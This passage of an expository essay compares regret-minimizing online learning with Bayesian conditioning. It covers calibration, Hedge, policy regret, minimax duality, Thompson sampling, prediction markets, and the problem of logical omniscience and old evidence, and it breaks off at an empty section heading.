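Forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%, and so on. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who randomizes can achieve this on any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who does not randomize cannot guarantee calibration, because an opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

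Bayesians have a related but weaker guarantee. As Foster and Vohra explain in a paper on repeated games, Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian's prior gives zero probability to the sequences on which their forecasts will not be calibrated. If the prior is wrong, those sequences may still occur.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show how to build a calibrated forecaster by minimizing regret. The forecaster chooses its forecast of rain at random from 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, with probabilities that it adjusts every day. Its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. Suppose it rains on half of the days with a forecast of 30%. Forecasting 50% on all those days would have reduced the average loss on them by $(0.5-0.3)^2 = 0.04$. "Internal regret" is regret at not having replaced one forecast with another in this way. Algorithms similar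 to Hedge keep internal regret low for every pair of forecasts, so any forecast that the forecaster uses often must be close to the frequency of rain on those days.

To measure how fast calibration improves, let $n_T(p)$ be the number of days with forecast $p$ and $m_T(p)$ the number of those days on which it rains. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, define the total error as

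$$\sum_p \big|\,m_T(p) - p\,n_T(p)\,\big|.$$

The expected error of Foster and Vohra's method grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the error per day tends to zero. Nobody improved on this rate for over two decades. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) then reduced the exponent by a small, unspecified amount and proved that an opponent can force an error of order $T^{0.54389}$. Dai and Fishelson have since proved an explicit exponent of about 0.663. The 2024 result relied on an existence proof that did not provide an efficient algorithm, which is a drawback for a bounded agent. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) provides an efficient algorithm.

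Calibration isn't evidence of expertise, because anyone can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) consider a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging forecasters by this error, the Brier score, which depends on both their calibration and how well they tell wet days from dry ones.

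Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi discuss a stricter form of calibration that must also hold on selected days, such as odd-numbered days or days that follow three dry ones. A learner can meet any countable list of these requirements to within a small error. Checking odd and even days separately would expose the forecaster who always says 50%, but someone has to think to include that check.

### A guarantee that a bounded agent can use

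The Bayesian error bounds based on $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ hold only if the true process is among the agent's hypotheses. Hedge's bound doesn't require this, so it applies even to an embedded agent. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe low regret as a kind of robustness. If the experts are the hypotheses of a statistical model, a learner with low regret does almost as well as the best of them, even if none is true.

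The comparison class is also useful for a bounded agent because it can be limited to strategies the agent has the computing power to run. For example, if a designer chooses 1,000 forecasting programs that each take a second to run, Hedge needs about 1,000 seconds per round plus a little arithmetic. It is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best program, and this guarantee doesn't require knowing what an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would have forecast.

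However, computing time grows in proportion to $N$, even though regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$. An agent that could run any one of the programs may be unable to run all of them, so it does not always have enough computing power to match the best strategy it could run.

Some large classes of strategies have efficient algorithms that don't need to run through the strategies one by one. Suppose the class contains every strategy that follows one of 1,000 experts at a time and switches between them at most nine times in 10,000 rounds. The class has more than $10^{60}$ strategies, yet Hedge's regret is at most about 834, or 0.083 per round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that efficient algorithms exist for this class. The learner can therefore do well when the best expert changes from time to time, without knowing when the changes will come.

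### Kosoy's case for guarantees in each environment

Hedge's theorem is about prediction and repeated choice. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that a theory of intelligent agents needs "frequentist guarantees" more generally. These are proofs that an agent will approach optimal behavior in every environment of a given class, rather than on average across the class.

Kosoy proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact. By this definition, an agent learns which of several environments is real by converging to the best behavior for that environment, which is what a regret guarantee ensures. The proofs of such guarantees also show how much data an agent needs. Kosoy considers this essential for judging, for example, whether an AI system could learn human values in a practical amount of time.

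Another argument is that we live in only one universe. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over a large ensemble of possible universes, but a good average alone gives no reason to expect it to do especially well in ours. Li and Teng's predictor, which fails badly in one rare environment, shows how much performance in a single environment can differ from the average.

Kosoy's evolutionary argument appeals to human success at tasks such as rocket design. A Bayesian can reply that evolution tried many priors and kept one that happens to suit our universe, so no general guarantee is necessary. But this does not explain why a simple prior lets an agent with limited computing power do so well at tasks so unlike those that shaped the prior. Human success is at least some evidence for Kosoy's view, though we cannot infer from one species in one universe how broad the guarantee would be.

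These arguments are compatible with using priors. In pure prediction, a Bayesian mixture has a guarantee for each environment it includes. Kosoy's arguments matter more for agents that act, as the dogmatic prior shows. Kosoy also defends expected utility, and she wants an agent that satisfies both that standard and regret minimization. Her proposed guarantees cover a class of environments, which must exclude traps, while Hedge's guarantee covers every possible sequence of losses.

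### What low regret leaves out

A regret bound guarantees good performance only if the comparison class contains a good strategy, but a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all bad has the same problem. The regret minimizer's bound at least still holds when every expert is wrong. Adding a promising strategy to the class increases the bound only slightly, though neither approach explains where such strategies come from.

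The guarantee also requires many rounds. With 1,000 experts, Hedge needs about 345 rounds to lower the limit on regret per round to 0.1, and about 34,500 to lower it to 0.01. After one round, the limit is 1.86, which is useless when no loss can exceed 1. The rounds don't have to resemble one another, so an agent can count all its small decisions as one long sequence, but this doesn't help with rare, very high-stakes decisions. If a single loss can be as large as $M$, an opponent can force any learner to lose an amount of order $M \ln N$, even when the best expert loses nothing.

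In some environments, learning unavoidably takes a huge number of rounds. In Kosoy's example, an agent gets no reward until it enters an entire password correctly. If the password is 20 bits long, someone who knows it can describe the environment briefly and earn the reward in 20 steps, but an agent that doesn't know it needs about half a million attempts on average. Therefore, no agent can be guaranteed to learn quickly in every environment that has a short description, even if it can always start again.

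A more basic problem arises when the learner's actions affect later events. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather forecasting, where the outcomes do not depend on the forecasts, with the stock market, where competitors react to what a trader does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in the second kind of setting. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the actions $x_1,\dots,x_t$. To compare the learner with an expert who always plays $y$, ordinary regret uses the total

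$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,y).$$

Each term is the loss from playing $y$ after the learner's actual history, but a learner that always played $y$ would have had a different history. A learner could therefore keep its regret low by making conditions worse. Suppose that after one particular action, every option has the maximum loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action loses 1 in every round after the first, but it has almost no regret because every alternative has the same loss in those rounds.

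Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing $y$ from the start:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)\Big] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. If there are two actions, the learner starts with one of them, say A, with probability at least one half. Suppose the first round carries no loss, and every later round carries a loss of 1 if the learner started with A and 0 otherwise. Its expected loss over $T$ rounds is then at least $(T-1)/2$, whereas it would have lost nothing by always playing B. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because its choices after the first round don't affect its loss.

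The learner can do much better if losses depend only on the current action and the last $m$ actions before it. The learner divides the rounds into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and gives the block's average loss to an ordinary regret-minimizing algorithm as the loss for a single round. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the learner's losses are the same as if it had always played that block's action. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the block method's policy regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$.

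One example is EXP3, a relative of Hedge for learners who see only the loss of the action they chose. With two actions, a million rounds, $m = 1$ and blocks of 47 rounds, its policy regret is at most about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. Without blocks, its ordinary regret over the same number of rounds is at most about 3,100. Arora and colleagues point out that $m = 1$ is enough to model the cost of switching actions. The method gives no protection against an action whose effects never wear off.

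## Where the two approaches give the same answer

Daily rain forecasts do not change the weather, so the learner does not have to account for lasting effects of its own actions. If forecasts are scored by logarithmic loss, a Bayesian who conditions on each day's weather is already minimizing regret.

### Conditioning keeps regret low on every sequence

Let $h(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ be the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives to a whole sequence of weather, and let $P$ be the average of these probabilities weighted by the prior. The Bayesian's probability for the outcome of day $t$ is $P(y_1,\dots,y_t)/P(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$. When we multiply these fractions for all $T$ days, everything cancels except $P(y_1,\dots,y_T)$. A sum of terms that are never negative is at least as large as any one of them, so for every hypothesis $h^*$,

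$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \sum_h \pi(h)\,h(y_1,\dots,y_T) \;\ge\; \pi(h^*)\,h^*(y_1,\dots,y_T).$$

Total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. If $\hat L_T$ is the Bayesian's total loss and $L_T(h^*)$ is that of the hypothesis, then

$$\hat L_T \;\le\; L_T(h^*) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi(h^*)}.$$

This regret bound holds on every sequence because its proof requires no assumptions about how the weather is generated. The Bayesian error bounds discussed earlier start from the same inequality, but they hold only if the true process is on the list. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the regret bound for what they call a mixture forecaster, and they avoid the word "Bayesian" because their setting involves no beliefs about the outcomes.

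For the forecaster with a dry-climate and a wet-climate hypothesis, the limit is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so its regret stayed below 0.7 even in the valley where it rained every other day. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is 6.9, no matter how many days the forecaster works.

The bound is uninformative for a prior spread over a continuum, such as all constant forecasts between 0 and 1, because no single forecast has positive weight. Regret then grows slowly with time. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with a uniform prior, regret after $T$ days is at most $\ln(T+1)$, or 9.2 after 10,000 days. A prior with more weight near 0 and 1 lowers this bound to $\tfrac12 \ln T + \ln 2$, or 5.3. With this prior, the forecast after $k$ wet days out of $n$ is $(k+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which Polson and Zantedeschi also recommend over the raw frequency.

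No method can guarantee less than about 4.8 in this case. The method that achieves 4.8 gives each sequence a probability proportional to the probability that the best constant forecast in hindsight gives it. It must know $T$ in advance, and in general its forecasts involve sums with exponentially many terms. The Bayesian forecast needs only a count and a division, so a bounded agent can use far less computation in exchange for about half a unit of extra loss.

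### Hedge as Bayes' rule with a different likelihood

Conditioning multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the outcome, which is $e^{-\ell}$ if $\ell$ is its logarithmic loss. Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ can be any loss. In *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017), Hedge starts from a prior over experts, and the update is

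$$\pi_{t+1}(i) = \frac{\pi_t(i)\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j \pi_t(j)\,e^{-\eta \ell_{j,t}}}.$$

Statisticians call the same formula generalized Bayes. According to *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), it does not require a likelihood, so an agent can use it to weigh strategies that make no probability forecasts, such as rules for choosing a route to work. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (2024) notes that any algorithm for Bayesian inference over a discrete set can run Hedge, and that approximate algorithms can be used if no exact one is fast enough.

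The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much each observation counts. After one wet day, ordinary conditioning raises the probability of the wet climate from 1/2 to 2/3. With the logarithmic loss and $\eta = 1/2$, it rises only to 0.59 and takes a second wet day to reach 2/3. With $\eta = 2$, one wet day raises it to 0.80. In the limit as $\eta$ approaches zero, the weights stay at the prior. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) points out that Hedge turns into following the leader as $\eta$ goes to infinity. Conditioning needs no learning rate because probabilities have a fixed scale. For most losses, the effect of $\eta$ depends on the units, so an agent that switched from counting its losses in dollars to cents would have to divide $\eta$ by 100 to keep the same weights.

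To see why $\eta = 1$ is not always a good choice, we can split Hedge's regret into two parts, as de Rooij and colleagues do. They define the "mix loss" in round $t$ as

$$m_t = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_i p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}.$$

The total mix loss exceeds the best expert's loss by at most $(\ln N)/\eta$, by the argument used above for the Bayesian mixture. With the logarithmic loss and $\eta = 1$, the mix loss is exactly the loss of the Bayesian's averaged forecast, so the same bound applies to that forecast's regret. For losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's expected loss can exceed the mix loss by up to $\eta/8$ in every round. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and $\eta = 1$, the limit on regret is $6.9 + 1{,}250$, or about 1,257, compared with 186 at the learning rate that minimizes this limit. That rate is much smaller than 1, so the learner treats each loss as much weaker evidence.

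A few other losses, like the logarithmic loss, allow a limit on regret that does not grow with time. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) explains that a property called mixability determines which losses do. The squared error of a rain forecast is mixable, and under this loss a learner that averages the experts' forecasts with $\eta = 1/2$ has a regret of at most $2\ln N$, or 13.8 for 1,000 experts.

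*Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) points out that every positive $\eta$ gives a coherent update, in the sense that the agent reaches the same weights whether it processes the data all at once or in batches. Bayesian coherence in this sense therefore doesn't determine which $\eta$ to use. Lewis's argument uses a stronger form of coherence. If the two-climate forecaster uses its weights as betting prices and plans to update with $\eta = 1/2$, Lewis's bookmaker can take about 3.6 cents from it for every dollar staked. However, the bookmaker can collect only if someone eventually establishes which climate is real, which is impossible if both hypotheses are false.

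When the model may be wrong, there is a case for a low learning rate $\eta$. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen's "Safe Bayes" method, which uses a small $\eta$ because the posterior may otherwise fail to settle on a good hypothesis. De Rooij and colleagues' AdaHedge algorithm adjusts $\eta$ based on the losses. It starts by following the leader and lowers $\eta$ as the gap between Hedge's loss and the mix loss builds up, so it can keep learning quickly when the data are easy.

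### Wealth as a posterior

The same rule appears in betting. A Kelly bettor stakes whatever amount maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study a market of only Kelly bettors, who take the price as given. They prove that supply and demand balance when the price of a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens equals the average of the bettors' probabilities for that event, weighted by wealth.

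Suppose one bettor has $75 and gives rain a probability of 0.7, while another has $25 and gives it 0.4. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains then costs $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.625$ dollars. The first bettor spends $15 on 24 of these tickets, and the second spends $9 on 24 tickets that pay $1 each if it stays dry. The winner receives the $24 that the two bettors paid in total.

| | Wealth before | If it rains | If it stays dry |
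|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor who gives rain 0.7 | $75 | $84 | $60 |
| Bettor who gives rain 0.4 | $25 | $16 | $40 |

If we treat the two bettors as hypotheses and their shares of the wealth as the prior, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a posterior probability of $0.75 \times 0.7/0.625 = 0.84$ after rain, which is exactly the first bettor's new share. Rain multiplies each bettor's wealth by their probability of rain divided by the price. The bettors' beliefs stay fixed, but money moves between them just as probability moves between hypotheses. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 bettors had fixed beliefs picked at random, and the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. After those 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly.

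The market also gives a very short proof of the regret bound. Let the total wealth be 1, and let bettor $i$ start with a share $w_i$. If $L$ is the total logarithmic loss of the market price and $L_i$ is that of the bettor's forecasts, the bettor ends with $w_i e^{L-L_i}$. Nobody can own more than all the money, so

$$w_i\,e^{L - L_i} \le 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

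Cautious gamblers often stake only a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount. If everyone uses the same fraction, $\lambda$ acts much like a learning rate as long as the bettors' beliefs are close to the price. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the first bettor above would hold 79.5% of the wealth after rain, while Hedge with $\eta = 1/2$ would give the first hypothesis 79.9% of the weight.

Another kind of market leads to Hedge itself. An automated market maker sells tickets on $N$ possible outcomes. In a popular design, the price of a ticket on outcome $i$ is proportional to $e^{q_i/b}$, where $q_i$ is the number of those tickets sold so far and $b$ is a constant. In *Connections Between Markets and Learning*, Chen and Wortman Vaughan treat each outcome as an expert and the number of tickets sold on it as that expert's loss with the sign reversed. The prices are then identical to Hedge's weights. They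 also show that any market maker of this general type whose own losses are bounded yields an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Logical inductors, discussed below, also get their probabilities from a market.

### A prior chosen by an opponent

The two standards are also linked for losses that are not mixable, if an opponent chooses the prior. In the village's choice, the only regrets are 2 for an outdoor fair in rain and 5 for an indoor fair in dry weather. If the village may choose at random, it minimizes its worst-case expected regret by holding the fair outdoors with probability 5/7. Its expected regret is then 10/7, or about 1.43, whether or not it rains.

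Suppose instead that an opponent sets the probability of rain and tells the village, which then minimizes its expected regret. The opponent's best choice is also 5/7, where both fairs have an expected regret of 10/7. At any other probability, one of the fairs has an expected regret below 10/7. Statisticians call this prior least favourable.

The two numbers agree because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. For finitely many environments $\theta$, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) uses it to show that

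$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R_T(\pi;\theta)] \;=\; \max_{\mu}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[R_T(\pi;\theta)],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, possibly a random one, and $\mu$ is a prior. The left side is the best worst-case regret, and the right side is the best Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the right side is clearly no larger than the left. Von Neumann's theorem supplies the other direction.

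Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, proved a version for long games in which the opponent reacts to the learner's past choices. They assume that the learner picks from a convex and compact set (roughly, a bounded set that includes its edges), that the opponent picks from a compact set, and that the loss $\ell(z,f)$ is bounded, continuous and convex in the learner's choice $f$. The best worst-case regret is then

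$$\sup_{\mathbf p}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \inf_{f_t}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Z_t,f_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}\big] \;-\; \inf_f \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(Z_t,f)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf p$ is a probability distribution over entire sequences of outcomes. The first sum is the loss of a Bayesian who has prior $\mathbf p$, conditions on the past and makes the best choice for the next round. The second is the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

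The proof works backward from the last round. The opponent loses nothing by picking a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. The expected regret is linear in this distribution and convex in the learner's choice, so von Neumann's minimax theorem lets the two players swap their order of play. The learner now knows the distribution and can respond as a Bayesian would. The same step then applies to each earlier round. If the loss is not convex, the learner can randomize.

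A Bayesian with the least favourable prior can still have high regret, because the theorem only equates two numbers. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast of rain and the outcome, and the two experts are "always rain" and "always dry". Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's formula for such experts shows that a fair coin is the least favourable prior and that the best worst-case regret over 100 days is about 4. But someone who believes each day's weather is a fair coin flip expects to lose the same amount whatever they forecast, so they might forecast "dry" every day. If it rained every day, their regret would be 100.

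Researchers use duality to prove that good algorithms exist without constructing them. They bound the Bayesian regret for every prior and conclude that some algorithm meets the same bound in the worst case. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, extended the theorem that justifies this step to learners with limited feedback. They proved that when a learner has $k$ actions and sees only the loss of the one it chose, the best worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2kT}$. For two actions and a million rounds, this bound is 2,000, compared with about 3,100 for EXP3's guarantee. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives a bound for a Thompson-sampling agent that knows its opponent's strategy, then uses duality to show that some agent can do almost as well without knowing it.

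### Thompson sampling against an adversary

A Bayesian who is indifferent between several actions can choose one by Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the posterior. In *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, Terenin and Negrea (2025) ask whether Thompson sampling can also protect a learner from an adversary when the learner sees every expert's reward after each round.

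Terenin and Negrea's learner has a prior over the adversary's future moves, not over which expert is best. In each round it simulates the remaining rounds from this prior, adds the simulated rewards to each expert's actual total so far, and follows the expert with the highest sum. They prove that the learner's regret is the sum of "prior regret" and "excess regret". Prior regret is the expected regret if the adversary behaved as the prior describes, and excess regret comes from the difference between the prior and the adversary's actual behavior.

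For $N$ experts, the prior treats every reward as independent Gaussian noise. This noise resembles the fair coin flips that cause every learner to incur regret, so the prior regret is of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. The hard part of the proof is showing that no adversary can push the excess regret above the same order. Thompson sampling therefore matches the best possible worst-case regret up to a constant factor. It is also related to Hannan's method, which adds noise to the experts' totals, but in Thompson sampling the noise shrinks as fewer rounds remain to be simulated. Earlier proofs had excluded this case.

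Terenin and Negrea also prove a result for infinitely many experts. Suppose the learner picks a number between 0 and 1 each round, rewards are at most $\beta$ in size, and the reward changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit change in the number. With a prior over random continuous curves, regret is of order $\beta\sqrt{T\ln(1+\lambda)}$. They expect this to be the best possible order but do not prove it. The learner also has to find the highest point of a simulated curve every round, which could be difficult if it must pick many numbers at once.

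This prior prepares the learner for a strong opponent. The learner does not have to believe it, and independent noise would be strange to expect from real experts. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (Xu and Zeevi, 2023) drops the fixed prior altogether. Its algorithm constructs new "algorithmic beliefs" in every round by solving an optimization problem, then acts on a Bayesian posterior computed from them.

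*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that forecasts that only correct past errors can pass tests that true probabilities would pass. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain, a forecaster can pass by repeating yesterday's weather as today's forecast. After $T$ days, the average forecast and the frequency differ by at most $1/T$. Perdomo and Recht also construct forecasts that pass much larger sets of tests on any sequence, including one chosen by an adversary.

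### Where the agreement ends

The two-climate forecaster's regret depends heavily on the loss function. Under the logarithmic loss, its regret is below 0.7 on every sequence. Suppose it must also say "rain" or "dry" each evening and loses 1 for each wrong call. An agent that maximizes expected utility gains nothing by randomizing, so it says whichever is more probable. An opponent can then force a regret of at least half the number of days, as with any predictable learner.

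Duality requires the least favourable prior, but Bayesians usually choose their priors for other reasons. The experiments in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggest that when an agent must choose among slot machines, this prior makes the machines as hard to tell apart as possible. An agent with good evidence that the machines differ a lot would be foolish to adopt it. In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved a different kind of guarantee, which holds only if the agent's prior is right. If the machines are independent and change only when played, Thompson sampling chooses a wrong machine at most twice as often as any other policy, on average over the prior.

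Limited computation also weakens the connection. Terenin and Negrea note that an optimal adversary's moves depend on one another across rounds, which makes the least favourable prior intractable in general. Even under the logarithmic loss, an agent that can only approximate its posterior may lose the constant bound. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) bounds the extra regret for a family of models in which approximations of size $m$ have an error that depends on a constant $\zeta > 1$. One term in the bound is of order $T m^{1-\zeta}$ and grows linearly in $T$ if $m$ is fixed. If $m$ grows like $T^{1/\zeta}$, the regret is of order $T^{1/\zeta}$, the best possible for these models. An agent that learns for longer therefore needs a larger approximation to keep this guarantee.

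Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi observe that their framework has no states to represent how a decision maker changes its surroundings. Duality can still hold when actions have lasting effects, but the shared regret value may be very large. In the earlier example, one of two first actions, A or B, causes a loss of 1 in every later round. Under the least favourable prior, A and B are equally likely to be the bad action, and the best Bayesian regret and the best worst-case regret are both $(T-1)/2$. If the agent has evidence that A is bad with probability 99%, a Bayesian starts with B and expects to lose only $0.01(T-1)$. An agent that minimizes worst-case regret still chooses between A and B with equal probability.

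## Why thinking longer is not conditioning

The forecaster in the earlier examples learned only from the weather. It could also revise its forecast by working through the equations of the atmosphere, without observing anything new. Conditioning does not describe this kind of learning, because the axioms of probability require logical omniscience.

### Certain of every theorem

Suppose that claim $A$ logically implies claim $B$. Then $B$ is true whenever $A$ is, so

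$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \;\ge\; P(A).$$

A theorem follows from any claim, including those the reasoner is already certain of. A coherent reasoner must therefore assign probability 1 to every theorem, which makes it logically omniscient.

No one has computed the decimal digit of pi in position $10^{100}$, so a sensible person gives a probability of 1/10 to its being 7. But the definition of pi fixes the digit, so a coherent reasoner must give this claim a probability of either 1 or 0. Such a reasoner cannot learn anything by calculating the digit and conditioning on the result, because conditioning on a claim with probability 1 changes no belief, and the formula for conditioning is undefined for a claim with probability 0.

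The sensible person's price of $0.10 is open to a Dutch book, but a bookmaker must know the digit to tell whether to buy or sell the ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent could avoid the risk of a sure loss in such cases by setting a price of 0 or 1 and hoping to be right, even though a price in between would reflect its evidence better.

A Bayesian who regards the computer as a black box can treat the calculation as an experiment and condition on the computer printing a 7. But if an agent knows the program and trusts the hardware, the output follows from what the agent knows, so coherence requires the agent to be certain of the output before the computer starts.

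In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber finds the requirement of logical omniscience absurd. He argues that not knowing the smallest prime number above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Mercury's orbit

One could accept omniscience as an idealization about mathematics and still hope that conditioning describes how scientists learn from observation. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a difficulty for this view, the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the ground that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Let $E$ be the fact about the orbit and $H$ the theory. Everyone already knew $E$, so $P(E)$ and $P(E \mid H)$ were both 1, and

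$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = P(H).$$

The orbit could not have supported the theory at all. A little doubt about $E$ barely changes this. Jeffrey proves in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that if $E$ already has a probability of 0.99, conditioning on it cannot change the probability of any hypothesis by more than 0.01.

Garber separates two questions. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for general relativity today, when nobody's confidence rises on hearing of it. It may be enough that the orbit would have raised our confidence if we hadn't known about it. The second is how Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, which this counterfactual cannot explain. Garber's explanation is that Einstein discovered the logical fact that his equations implied the known orbit. A logically omniscient reasoner would have seen this as soon as it thought of the equations,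 so the problem of old evidence comes from assuming logical omniscience.

Garber considers two ways to represent such a discovery. In the first, the agent aims for coherence but may not achieve it. When it learns that $H$ implies $E$, it sets $P(E \mid H)$ to 1 and repairs its other beliefs as well as it can. This doesn't determine even whether $H$ should become more or less probable. In the second, the claim "$H$ implies $E$" has its own probability, which may be below 1, and the agent conditions on the claim when it learns that it is true. The discovery then supports $H$ exactly when the agent had considered the claim more probable if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false. Suppose Einstein had given his theory a probability of 0.3, and had given the claim that it implied the observed orbit a probability of 0.6 if the theory was true and 0.1 if it was false. The discovery would have raised the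 theory's probability to $0.18/0.25 = 0.72$.

Jeffrey, who develops this second approach, shows that a successful implication can also count against a theory. If a theory of acupuncture implied the correct value of the gravitational red shift, we should suspect that it implies everything and so contradicts itself.

Howson argues that no solution in Garber's style can work and that a straightforward classical one exists. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, Demski says the usual Bayesian answer is to pretend that all the hypotheses were there from the start. On that assumption, general relativity gained support when astronomers measured Mercury's orbit, decades before anyone had thought of the theory. This may describe well how strongly the orbit supports relativity, but it is a poor model of a bounded agent, which cannot list every theory in advance or see at once what each one implies.

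### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

Jeffrey holds that conditioning is one of many legitimate ways to change one's mind. He still considers himself a Bayesian, in the sense that he recommends maximizing expected utility relative to some set of probabilities. He calls his position radical probabilism because beliefs need not rest on anything certain: "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots."

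One assumption he drops is that learning makes the agent certain of some proposition. In an example he takes from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and you know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with about equal probability. After hearing the voice, you give Gielgud a probability of 0.9. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but you couldn't put it into a sentence or recognize the sentence if someone else wrote it down, so you have no proposition to condition on.

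Jeffrey also gives up the requirement that an agent have a definite probability for every claim. Someone who gives $A$ a probability of 0.3 and $B$ a probability of 0.8 need not assign one to $A$ and $B$ both being true, though any probability they do assign must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* adds that radical probabilism rejects any ideal, unbiased starting point for learning. Jeffrey keeps the axioms of probability as a standard for beliefs at a single time, so radical probabilism is mainly a view about how beliefs change. It does not by itself determine what someone should believe about a distant digit of pi.

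For cases like the recording, Jeffrey proposed a rule now known as the Jeffrey update. Let $E_1,\dots,E_n$ be a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and suppose that experience changes their probabilities from $P_1(E_i)$ to $P_2(E_i)$. Then for any claim $A$,

$$P_2(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_1(A \mid E_i)\,P_2(E_i).$$

The forecaster in Lewis's betting argument gave rain a probability of 1/2 if the barometer fell, and the same figures imply 1/8 if it stayed steady. Suppose a glance at the barometer in bad light raises the forecaster's probability of a fall from 0.2 to 0.7. The new probability of rain is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.125$, or about 0.39. If the forecaster were certain of the fall, the formula would give 0.5, as conditioning does.

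The rule is correct only if experience leaves the conditional probabilities $P(A \mid E_i)$ unchanged, a condition Jeffrey calls rigidity. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, describes a case where an agent must obey it. Suppose the forecaster will read the barometer properly in the morning and learn nothing else before then. Its probability of rain will then be either 0.5 or 0.125. Tonight's probability must be an average of the two, weighted by its confidence in a fall, or a bookmaker can profit from the difference.

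Thinking often violates rigidity. Suppose the barometer falls, and a forecaster spends an hour reviewing what it knows about storms in the valley, then raises its probability of rain given a fall from 50% to 60%. The forecaster had not planned this change, and no shift in its confidence about the barometer explains it. With finitely many possibilities, one can still describe almost any change as a Jeffrey update by letting each $E_i$ be a complete description of the world, but Jeffrey comments that this amounts to starting over from scratch.

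### Betting against an agent with no plan

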